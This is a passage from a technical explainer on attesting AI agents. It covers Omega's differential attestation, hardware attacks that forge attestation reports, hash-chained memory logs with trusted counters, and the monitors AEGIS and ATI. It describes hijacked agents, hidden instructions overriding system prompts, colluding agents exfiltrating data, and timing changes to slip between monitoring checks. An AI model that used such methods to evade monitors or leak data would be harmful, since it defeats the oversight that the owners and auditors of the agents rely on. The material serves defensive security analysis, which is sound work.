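Before using the GPU, Omega's platform obtains the GPU's own attestation report, which identifies the device and its firmware. The two then set up an encrypted channel, and the GPU rejects any request sent outside it. The model service has exclusive use of the GPU. Agents send prompts to this service through shared memory, so they can use the model but can't read its weights.

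The confidential mode slowed the model's text generation by less than 3%. Protecting the whole agent slowed it more. On a set of web tasks, each step took 36% longer on average in Omega than with agents in ordinary containers and an unprotected GPU. Omega was still 5% to 20% faster per step than a design that gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine.

### What Omega measures, and when

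Omega divides attestation into three phases, so that it measures each component only when that component is new.

In the first phase, at startup, the processor hashes the monitor before the virtual machine runs. The monitor then loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform. Omega hashes both, extends the register with each hash, and compares the hashes with reference values built into the monitor. If either hash doesn't match, startup stops.

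The second phase happens once for each user. The user sends a nonce, and Omega returns a report signed by AMD's security processor. The report contains the nonce, a hash of a new public key, and a hash of the GPU's report, so a single signature covers both processors. The user also receives the GPU's report and the startup measurements. If everything matches, the user and Omega agree on a shared key, which encrypts all later requests.

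The third phase happens with each request, which includes a new nonce and the user's policy. The first time somebody uses an agent, Omega fetches the agent's code, model, policy and any adapters (small sets of weights that customise a model) from a registry, hashes them and keeps the hashes in protected memory. When the agent finishes, Omega hashes the input, the user's policy and the result, adds the stored hashes and the nonce, and returns the result with a short report. Bodea and colleagues call this *differential attestation*, because each report needs new measurements only for what has changed.

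For the payment agent, the short report could show that a particular agent, model and policy turned a particular invoice into a request to pay Northfield Paper $340. An auditor who questions the payment can rule out a substituted model. But the report doesn't show whether $340 was the right amount, or whether the agent relied on a false note from its long-term memory, which Omega keeps in a separate encrypted log.

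### What the reports cost

Bodea and colleagues timed each kind of measurement, averaging over 100 runs.

| What Omega attests | Time | When it has to repeat this |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s | After a restart or a platform release |
| Model | 15.6 s | When the model changes |
| Agent | 1.6 s | When the agent's code changes |
| Input and output | About 0.2 s | With every request |

Measuring everything takes 25.7 seconds, so a platform that did this for every request would need 25.7*n* seconds for *n* requests. If it reuses the hashes of the fixed parts, it needs 25.5 + 0.2*n* seconds. For 100 requests, reusing the hashes cuts the total from about 43 minutes to 45.5 seconds. For the company's 400 invoices a day, it cuts the total from almost three hours to less than two minutes.

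The remaining 0.2 seconds per request is small compared with the roughly 1.7 seconds that a single model call took in the policy tests. Changing the agent's code adds another 1.6 seconds, so the company has no reason to delay a fix because of attestation.

Reusing a hash is safe only while nothing can alter the component in memory. If an agent could overwrite the model after Omega had hashed it, every later report would still contain the approved hash. Safe reuse therefore depends on the privilege levels, which are supposed to prevent such a write.

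Bodea and colleagues have not yet shown this in practice. The prototype they evaluated lacked isolation by privilege level, and they ran it without trusted boot, the first phase described above. They measured how long the processor takes to switch between levels and estimated that isolation would slow a task by at most 0.03%. This makes the speed figures believable, but it doesn't test whether an agent can reach the monitor, the stored hashes or the policy checks. The attacks in their policy tests don't test this either, because they were attempts to misuse tools, not to break out of level 2.

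### What the proof establishes

Bodea and colleagues also checked the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that a protocol has a stated property. The model includes an attacker who controls the network and can read, change or drop any message. It allows any number of users and Omega instances to run the protocol at once. The first property concerns the second phase, in which the user and Omega agree on a key:

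AttU(*U*, *c*, *s*) at time *i* ⟹ AttG(*c*, *s*) at some time *j*, and K(*s*) at no time

AttU(*U*, *c*, *s*) means user *U* trusts the key *s* to give a secure channel to an Omega instance with configuration *c*. AttG(*c*, *s*) means a genuine instance with that configuration set up *s* with a user. K(*s*) means the attacker knows *s*. In words, if the user accepts the key, it came from a genuine Omega instance and the attacker never learns it.

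The second property is that if the user accepts the report that comes with a result, a genuine Omega instance has already computed that result for the request, using the agent, model and policy the request specified. The attacker learns neither the request nor the result. Tamarin proved both properties in about 200 seconds.

The proof covers a model of the protocol, not the Python and Linux code that implements it, so a programming error could still break either property. Bodea and colleagues verified the two phases separately and left out availability, since an attacker who can drop every message can always stop the service.

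They also made two assumptions. One is that Omega has secure, attested channels to the registry that supplies agents and models, for example over TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Later research casts doubt on this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection, and tried seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection so that a client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The flaw affects products in use, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

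The damage from an attack on Omega would probably depend on whether the attacker fed it the wrong agent code or impersonated it. If Omega received the wrong code, the hash of that code would appear in the report, and a user who knew the right hash would notice. If the attacker posed as Omega and the registry sent them a company's private model, no later report could undo the leak.

The other assumption is that attestation on the main processor and the GPU works correctly.

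### Attacks on the hardware that signs the reports

Since 2025, researchers have published four attacks that defeat confidential computing with cheap parts and some physical access to the server. Between them, the attacks affect Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

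| Attack | Access needed | Cost of parts | What it affects | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | Intel considers it out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Both consider it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system kernel | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Both consider it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
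| DDRop (September 2026) | One short visit, plus control of the host's software | $159 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | The researchers notified both before publishing |

Such attacks cost much less than security engineers had assumed. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

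These attacks can undermine attestation as well as the secrecy of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracts SGX's attestation key. Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from newer, fully updated Intel machines. They could then sign a report for any program on any computer, even one with no protection. They also defeated NVIDIA's confidential mode without breaking into the GPU, by presenting a GPU attestation from someone else's computer as their own.

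Omega guards against a borrowed GPU report by including the GPU report's hash in the main processor's report. This works only if the main processor's report is genuine, because an attacker who can forge that report can include the hash of any GPU report.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) reached the same result on Intel's TDX by a different method. They started a virtual machine that could contain any backdoor and made it pass attestation as an approved one. The attack requires physical access only once, to fit a device to the server, and everything afterwards happens in software. A technician could therefore fit the device in a few minutes at the rack, and somebody else could attack the server remotely months later. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers are publishing the device's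 design and the attack code.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also treats attacks through the motherboard as out of scope. Vendors could do little for machines already in service even if they wanted to. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

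Both companies had excluded physical attacks in their published documents, so neither broke a promise. But customers often buy confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the servers. Customers who still need the provider to guard the hardware may be trusting the provider more than they think.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Two other recent attacks on AMD processors use only software. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. In *SKYFALL*, privileged software extracts data from a confidential virtual machine. AMD has assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671.

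Mior is the more serious of the two for Omega. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which puts four of the attacks in this section out of scope, and probably SKYFALL too. But they do aim to stop a malicious hypervisor, which is the attacker in Mior. Mior falls outside their proof only because they assume that the hardware functions correctly.

Vendors can often fix flaws of this kind with new firmware, but they cannot fix the physical attacks that way. The verifier then has to require the new firmware. An attestation report includes the firmware version, and AMD derives the signing key partly from that version, so a machine with old firmware should not be able to pass as an updated one. A company that never updates its list of reference values will keep accepting machines with known flaws.

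### Which deployments are exposed

Confidential computing is already common enough for these attacks to matter. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organisations used it in production and another 57% said theirs were trying it out.

How much a deployment has to fear depends mostly on who can touch the server.

The payment company trusts its cloud provider but worries about its agent and malicious skills. An agent cannot physically attach a device to a server, so the physical attacks don't threaten the approval claim. The software attacks could threaten it if the agent escaped from its sandbox and took over a host that also ran the gateway's virtual machine. Running the gateway on a separate physical server prevents that.

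A company that uses attestation because it does not trust the provider's staff is in a weaker position. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get access: an insider in the data centre, tampering while the server is being delivered, and a legal order. An attacker who took the bank key from the gateway's memory this way could pay themselves without going through the $500 check. Attestation still helps this company against an attacker who has broken into only the provider's software, provided the firmware has no unfixed flaw like Mior. It shouldn't be the only protection for a secret valuable enough that someone might bribe a technician to get it.

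The most exposed deployments are networks that anyone can join with their own hardware, because the person with physical access may be the attacker. Several blockchain projects work this way and accept a computer once it presents a valid report. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could defeat the protections of BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month, and trade on its users' secrets undetected. They also extracted a key from another network, Secret, that let them obtain the master key protecting every user's data. A marketplace that ran people's agents on strangers' computers would have the same weakness.

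Some of these projects now check where a machine is before they trust it. A stricter method is to accept reports only from listed processors known to be in a secure building. This protects against stolen keys because each signing key belongs to one processor. An attacker can steal a key only from a machine they can reach, and that machine's processor isn't on the list. However, somebody has to vouch for the building, which brings back some of the trust that attestation was meant to remove.

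In principle, computing directly on encrypted data could remove the hardware from the trusted base. According to Forough and colleagues, this slows computation by a factor of 100 to 10,000, which rules it out for an agent that calls a large model dozens of times per task. The payment check only compares two numbers, so the slowdown would be acceptable there, but the gateway would still have to hold a usable bank key somewhere to make the payment.

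The bank or the auditor should therefore ask the company for the attestation report, the oldest firmware version its verifier accepts, and the name of whoever controls the building where the gateway's server stands.

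## Attesting what changes while the agent runs

The bank can now check that the approved payment gateway started on a genuine machine. It may also want to know which notes the agent had in its memory, and which skills it had loaded, when it requested a payment. The bank can't learn either from measured boot, because the notes have no reference value and the harness may load skills after startup.

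### The gap between check and use

Suppose the agent's machine produces an attestation report at 06:00, the harness loads a new skill at 10:15, and the agent requests a payment at 14:05. The report shows only what the machine had loaded by 06:00, so an auditor who reads it that evening won't see the skill or anything that altered a running program during the day. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

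The Cloud Security Alliance likewise says of AI infrastructure that attestation at startup confirms a system was clean when the work began, and that only continuous attestation confirms it stayed clean. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, has one layer of evidence for the hardware and firmware, another for the application's image, and a third for run-time state, which covers the kernel and the running processes.

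Repeated checks catch more changes than a single check, but they can still miss one that is reversed before the next check. If a verifier checks every *T* seconds, and an attacker makes a change at a random moment and reverses it after *d* seconds, the chance of catching it is *d*/*T* (for *d* below *T*). With one check a minute, a six-second change goes undetected nine times out of ten. An attacker who knows the schedule can always time such a change to fall between checks, so the verifier should at least check at random times.

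For a single file, the harness can ensure that it uses the same content it hashed by reading the file into protected memory once, then hashing and using that copy. If it hashes the file on disk and reads it again later, someone can swap the file in between. A verifier can check the hashes of the system prompt and approved skills against reference values. The agent's notes have no reference values, so the verifier needs another kind of evidence for them.

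| Approach | What the evidence covers | When a forbidden change comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Attest the program that controls writes | That program, and the rules that make it the only writer | At once, because the program refuses the write |
| Keep a tamper-evident history | The order and completeness of past entries | The next time somebody reads the history |
| Re-check the configuration | The model, system prompt and tool list | At the next request |
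| Attest behaviour | The agent's observed actions | Within about one reporting interval |

### Attesting the program that controls writes

The notes change every day, but the program that stores them doesn't have to. Suppose the company writes a small note program that is the only way into the agent's memory. It accepts text from the agent, adds the label that shows where the note came from, and never alters an existing note. A verifier can then reason about notes it has never seen, provided three things are true:

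1. The store was empty at the start, or in a state that the verifier had already accepted.
2. The note program puts a correct label on every note it adds.
3. Nothing else can write to the store.

This is a proof by induction. If the labels are correct before a write, they are correct after it, however many writes there are.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed this idea in 2004 as *semantic remote attestation*. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as attesting higher-level properties instead of only measuring code. The verifier checks the hash of a trusted language runtime, the kind of program that runs Java code, and the runtime examines the programs inside it and reports on their properties. For the payment agent, the note program would have the runtime's role.

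PRIMA, which Jaeger, Sailer and Shankar published in 2006, supplies evidence for the third condition. Jaeger and Sailer had earlier searched the SELinux policy for places where trusted programs took untrusted input. PRIMA measures the access policy as well as the code, so a remote verifier can work out which programs could have passed data to which others. In the company's case, the report would include a hash of the rules that let only the note program write to the memory folder. Without that hash, the verifier would know that a good note program was running but not whether the agent could bypass the program.

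A current example of this method applied to tool calls is cMCP, an open-source gateway between an agent and its tools that runs in hardware-protected memory. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the gateway checks each call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The hardware report includes a hash of the policy as it stood before the first call, so nobody can swap in another version later and claim it was the approved one. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the project's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), argues that a policy engine in ordinary software can't show that the policy on disk is the one that ran.

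A verifier can conclude from such a report that every note came in through the approved program and has the label that program gave it. The notes can still be false, because if the agent accepts a doctored invoice as real, the note program will store the wrong bank account number.

The argument is weakest after a restart, because the note program then has to load whatever the disk contains. If somebody has replaced those contents, the first condition fails.

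### Hash chains and trusted counters

A *hash chain* makes changes to stored history detectable. Each entry's chain value depends on the entry and on the previous chain value:

*v*ₙ = H(*v*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the hash of entry *n*, and *v*₀ is zero. This is the same operation as extending a register during measured boot, so the toy hash from that example works here too. H returns the remainder when its input is divided by 997.

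| Entry | Note | Hash of the note | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour Print sends its invoices by email | 215 | H(000215) = 215 |
| 2 | Harbour Print has a new contact person | 340 | H(215340) = 985 |
| 3 | Harbour Print is under fraud review, so ask a manager | 128 | H(985128) = 092 |
| 4 | Northfield Paper sends every invoice twice | 771 | H(092771) = 050 |

If somebody edits the second note and its hash becomes 341, the later chain values become 986, 095 and 059. The last value no longer matches the 050 that the note program stored.

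An attacker who can write to the disk could also replace the stored 050 with 059, since anyone can compute the hash function. The note program therefore uses a key that the attacker doesn't have to sign the number of entries and the latest chain value. After the fourth note, it signs the pair (4, 050).

The signature doesn't prevent a rollback attack. After the second note, the program signed (2, 985), and that signature is still valid. An attacker who kept a copy of the disk from that moment can restore it. The two remaining notes form a valid chain with a genuine signature, but the agent has lost the fraud warning and may pay Harbour Print's next bill.

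A *trusted counter* detects this. It is a number that can only go up, stored where someone who controls the disk cannot reset it, such as in a security chip or on separate servers. The note program adds one to it with each new entry, so it now reads 4. When the program restarts and finds a signed log with only two entries, it refuses to load it.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, use a signed hash chain without a counter as their log. Verification detected every edit they tried, but it didn't detect entries deleted from the end "because nothing records how long the chain should be". They also warn that anyone with the signing key could write a different history that passes every check. They suggest keeping the key in hardware, or giving independent witnesses a copy of the latest chain value.

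A counter also makes legitimate recovery harder. If the machine loses power after raising the counter but before writing the entry, the log looks as if somebody had rolled it back, so the company needs a recovery procedure for that case. Restoring last week's memory after an attack also looks like a rollback. To keep both the damage and the repair in the history, the company should leave the counter and the old entries alone and add a fifth entry, signed by a person, that makes the note program ignore the bad notes.

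### Omega's AgentStore

Omega, the platform that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, keeps long-term memory in a store of this kind, which Bodea and colleagues call AgentStore. Each application has its own log, and each time an agent saves its state, that state becomes one entry. The platform adds a value from a trusted counter to the entry, encrypts the result so that any change can be detected, and writes it out. When reading an entry back, the platform decrypts it and checks its integrity and counter value before the agent receives anything.

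The cloud operator's disk holds only encrypted data, and an old copy of that data fails the counter check. An agent's short-term memory never reaches the disk, because it stays in protected memory until the agent returns its result.

Encrypted storage can be slow in a confidential virtual machine. In the tests that motivated AgentStore, such a machine performed 273,000 small random reads per second, compared with 629,000 on bare hardware. Bodea and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the operating system kernel, so AgentStore bypasses it and accesses the storage device through shared memory.

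Omega also keeps an action log of launches, tool calls, policy decisions and results, and returns the relevant part with each answer. The platform writes this log in batches to save time. A host that cut the power before a batch reached the disk could presumably destroy that batch. The formal proofs for Omega cover its attestation exchanges but not the counter or either log.

If the chain is valid and the counter matches, a verifier can conclude that the log contains every entry the program wrote, unaltered and in the original order. The log may still omit events the program didn't detect. Khare, a developer who built a tracing tool for coding agents, warns that a process monitor can't stop an action outside the process it owns, and that a trace doesn't prove an action was allowed. If the payment agent starts a program that connects directly to a supplier's server, a log of the harness's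 tool calls won't include that connection, even though the log is complete and correct.

### Re-checking the model, prompt and tools

Agent Trust Infrastructure (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) covers agents that work across organisations. For example, a supplier's agent might ask the payment agent about an overdue invoice, and the company would like to know what the supplier's agent is running. A certificate proves who owns that agent, but it stays valid if somebody replaces the model or edits the instructions.

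In this design, each organisation gives its agents identity tokens, which can list the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the approved system prompt. If a token has such a list, every request must come with a signed report of what the agent is running now. The receiver compares the report with the list before its own model sees the request. The system also checks the certificate and each database call the agent makes, and logs the calls it allows.

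The evaluation used a simulation of eight organisations. It ran fourteen attacks on five small or older models, with five wordings and three repetitions each, and a panel of five models judged whether the system had stopped each attempt. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% with no defences to 84% with every defence enabled. The success rate on harmless tasks hardly changed, from 91% to 92%. The table gives the percentage stopped for the attacks most relevant to the configuration check.

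| Attack | No defences | With the configuration check |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 0 | 100 |
| Replace a tool | 79 | 100 |
| Edit the system prompt | 27 | 100 |
| Hide instructions in data the agent reads | 51 | 52 |

The three perfect scores are unsurprising, since the check compares exactly what those attacks change. They also show why the check has to exist outside the model, because a substituted model did the work and nothing in its behaviour revealed the substitution. The last row shows a limit, which is that approving a system prompt doesn't stop later text from overriding it. With every defence switched on, the figure was still 52%.

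The tests were also weaker than the design. The simulation checked the configuration once, when a request first arrived, and did not check agents that the request reached later. It recognised the tool by its module and function name, so an attacker who altered the code inside the function might have got past it. The monitor was about 350 lines of Python, small enough to meet Anderson's size requirement, but it ran in the same process as the agent, so it was not tamper-proof. The experiments also didn't use the signed reports between organisations, which are part of a separate software package.

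Even in that package, the agent's own host produces the report, so a verifier has to trust that host. The verifier can conclude only that the host reported the approved model, prompt and tools when the request was made. A compromised host can report the approved values while running something else. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware attestation as the remedy but haven't built it.

All the checks on one request took about 174 microseconds, nearly all of it spent verifying signatures. That is fast enough that the company could repeat the comparison before every payment, not just once per session. The remaining gap would be the few seconds between the check and the payment.

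### Checking whether actions fit the job

An agent with the right model, prompt and tools can still do the wrong thing. Li and colleagues designed AEGIS, also published in November 2026, for cases where hostile text has taken over an agent on a shared supercomputer. The agent has valid credentials and permission to read its user's files, and it can send data out inside its ordinary encrypted calls to a language model.

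AEGIS works in four steps:

1. The operator gives each job a signed profile of permitted behaviour: which files it may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, and how much data it may send.
2. A collector on each machine uses eBPF probes in the kernel to record the agent's file accesses, network connections and program launches as they happen. Once a second, it signs a bundle of this evidence.
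3. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also looks across agents, and raises an alert if one agent reads a file that another wrote shortly before.
4. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the job down, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues staged four attacks on a real machine: instructions hidden in a shared data file, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents that cooperated to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval between bundles. With bundles every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. The verifier used under 0.06% of the processor's time, but the probes caused a 24% to 28% slowdown in programs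 that only opened or read files.

The agents sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before detection. This is a tiny leak for a genomics dataset but enough for a bank key or a list of account numbers. A payment can also go through in half a second, so for the $500 limit, this kind of monitoring can only supplement a gateway that refuses the payment in advance.

In a separate experiment with four recorded attacks, detection depended heavily on the rules. The full system caught all four, but removing any one of four specialised checks let one through, and a profile that only restricted file paths caught none. One of those checks looks for known patterns of hostile text and is off by default, so an operator who keeps the default settings should expect to miss some attacks through compromised tools.

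AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. By the same calculation as for failed attacks, this rules out only false alarm rates above about 7% per action. The payment agent takes thousands of actions a week, so the company would want a much longer trial before letting such a system suspend jobs automatically.

If the evidence is clean, a verifier can conclude only that the collector saw nothing the profile forbids. System calls don't show what an encrypted message contains, so an agent that sends supplier data to its usual model provider, within its data limit, breaks no rule. A $300 payment to a thief's account would look like any other request to the gateway. The rule about files passed between agents covers only a limited period, so a backdoor that waits a week between collecting data and sending it would probably escape detection.

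Somebody also has to write the profile, and AEGIS can have a language model derive it from a description of the job. That would put the model in the trusted base for any claim about the agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues advise human review where the stakes are high. They also assume that the kernel, the collector and the job scheduler can be trusted. An outside auditor would need a hardware report on the kernel and the collector before relying on their signatures.

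### TRACE

*TRACE* (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common report format, so that an auditor who deals with many companies doesn't get a different one from each. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governance of TRACE and that the Coalition for Secure AI would take on the technical work.

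TRACE introduces little new machinery. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, lists existing standards that it combines, including the attester, verifier and relying party roles from RFC 9334. The result is one signed record. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* gives an example for a payments agent with these fields, among others:

- the agent's identity, and the name, version and weights hash of its model
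- the type of protected hardware and its measurement
- the hash of the policy, and whether the platform enforced it
- a hash of the list of tool calls, and how many there were
- the verifier's judgement, and a link to an entry in a public append-only registry

Some fields in this record are more trustworthy than others. The model is one of Anthropic's, and a customer who calls a hosted model can't hash its weights, so the value in the model field is an unverified claim unless the provider attests the weights. The hash of the tool calls lets an auditor confirm that a list of calls is the original, but the company still has to supply the list. The example has no field for the agent's memory, so a company that wanted to report a trusted counter would have to add one.

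A TRACE record can cover the tool calls that passed through an attested gateway, but it would miss any program that went around the gateway. TRACE also relies on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, so anyone who can forge attestation reports on that hardware can forge the basis of a record. Poireault quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that general adoption of TRACE would let people limit what agents may do and "prove what they actually did", but these gaps make the second claim too strong. The Agentic AI Foundation more carefully mentions the cheap memory attacks and writes that such evidence reduces the number of parties to trust but never to zero.

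TRACE is still at an early stage. Version 0.1 is a draft that may change incompatibly before version 1.0, and support for confidential graphics processors beyond NVIDIA's H100 is planned for version 0.2. *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* still labels the reference implementation, cMCP, a developer preview after its launch in June. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but its announcement names no company that runs TRACE in production. Automated builds can download the same package many times a day, so the download count doesn't measure how many organisations use it.

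Other groups are drafting overlapping formats. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines signed records of an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. Another draft submitted to the IETF covers records of agents' actions but leaves it to others to evaluate their contents.

### A sample report for the payment agent

The company could send its auditor a report like the one below for 3 November 2026, which marks each line as proved, recorded or asserted. *Proved* means the auditor can check the line with signatures and hashes, provided the hardware and the measured programs work as they should. *Recorded* means a program noted the event at the time, so the auditor has to trust that the program saw it and described it correctly. *Asserted* means nothing else in the report would look different if the line were false.

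| Line | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway runs on a genuine processor with accepted firmware | Proved | The processor signed a report containing the auditor's nonce |
| At 06:00 the machine loaded gateway release 44 and a policy file with a $500 limit | Proved | Both hashes match the reference values |
| Nothing altered the running gateway between 06:00 and 18:00 | Asserted | No measurement covers this period |
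| The payment log has 41 new entries, with none edited or removed | Proved | The hash chain, signature and trusted counter agree |
| The gateway made 39 payments of up to $500 and two larger ones | Recorded | The gateway wrote the entries |
| A manager's registered key signed both larger payments | Proved | Each signature covers the payee, account and amount |
| The manager read both requests before signing | Asserted | The company's procedures require it |
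| The agent had the approved system prompt and tool list for all 41 requests | Recorded | The agent's host reported the hashes each time |
| The model was the version that the company had tested | Asserted | The provider hosts the model |
| The agent's memory contains all 212 notes that the note program accepted | Proved | The trusted counter reads 212 |
| The agent wrote note 212 after opening invoice 2207 | Recorded | The harness supplied the label |
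| Northfield Paper changed its bank account in March | Asserted | This is the text of note 212 |
| The agent's programs opened no forbidden file and contacted no forbidden address | Recorded | A collector compared system calls with a list of rules |
| Only authorised staff had access to the server | Asserted | The data centre's operator confirms it |

Note 212 appears in three lines, each with a different mark. The auditor can be certain that the note is in the memory and fairly confident about how it got there, but cannot tell from these lines whether Northfield Paper has a new account.

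The approval claim depends most on the assertion that nothing altered the running gateway after 06:00. The company can shorten the period this assertion has to cover by restarting the gateway every hour from its verified image and producing a new report each time. An alteration in memory then lasts an hour at most. The auditor can also ask the bank for a list of payments. If the bank's list has 42 payments for the day and the log has 41, somebody has paid a bill without the gateway recording it, even though every signature in the report is valid.
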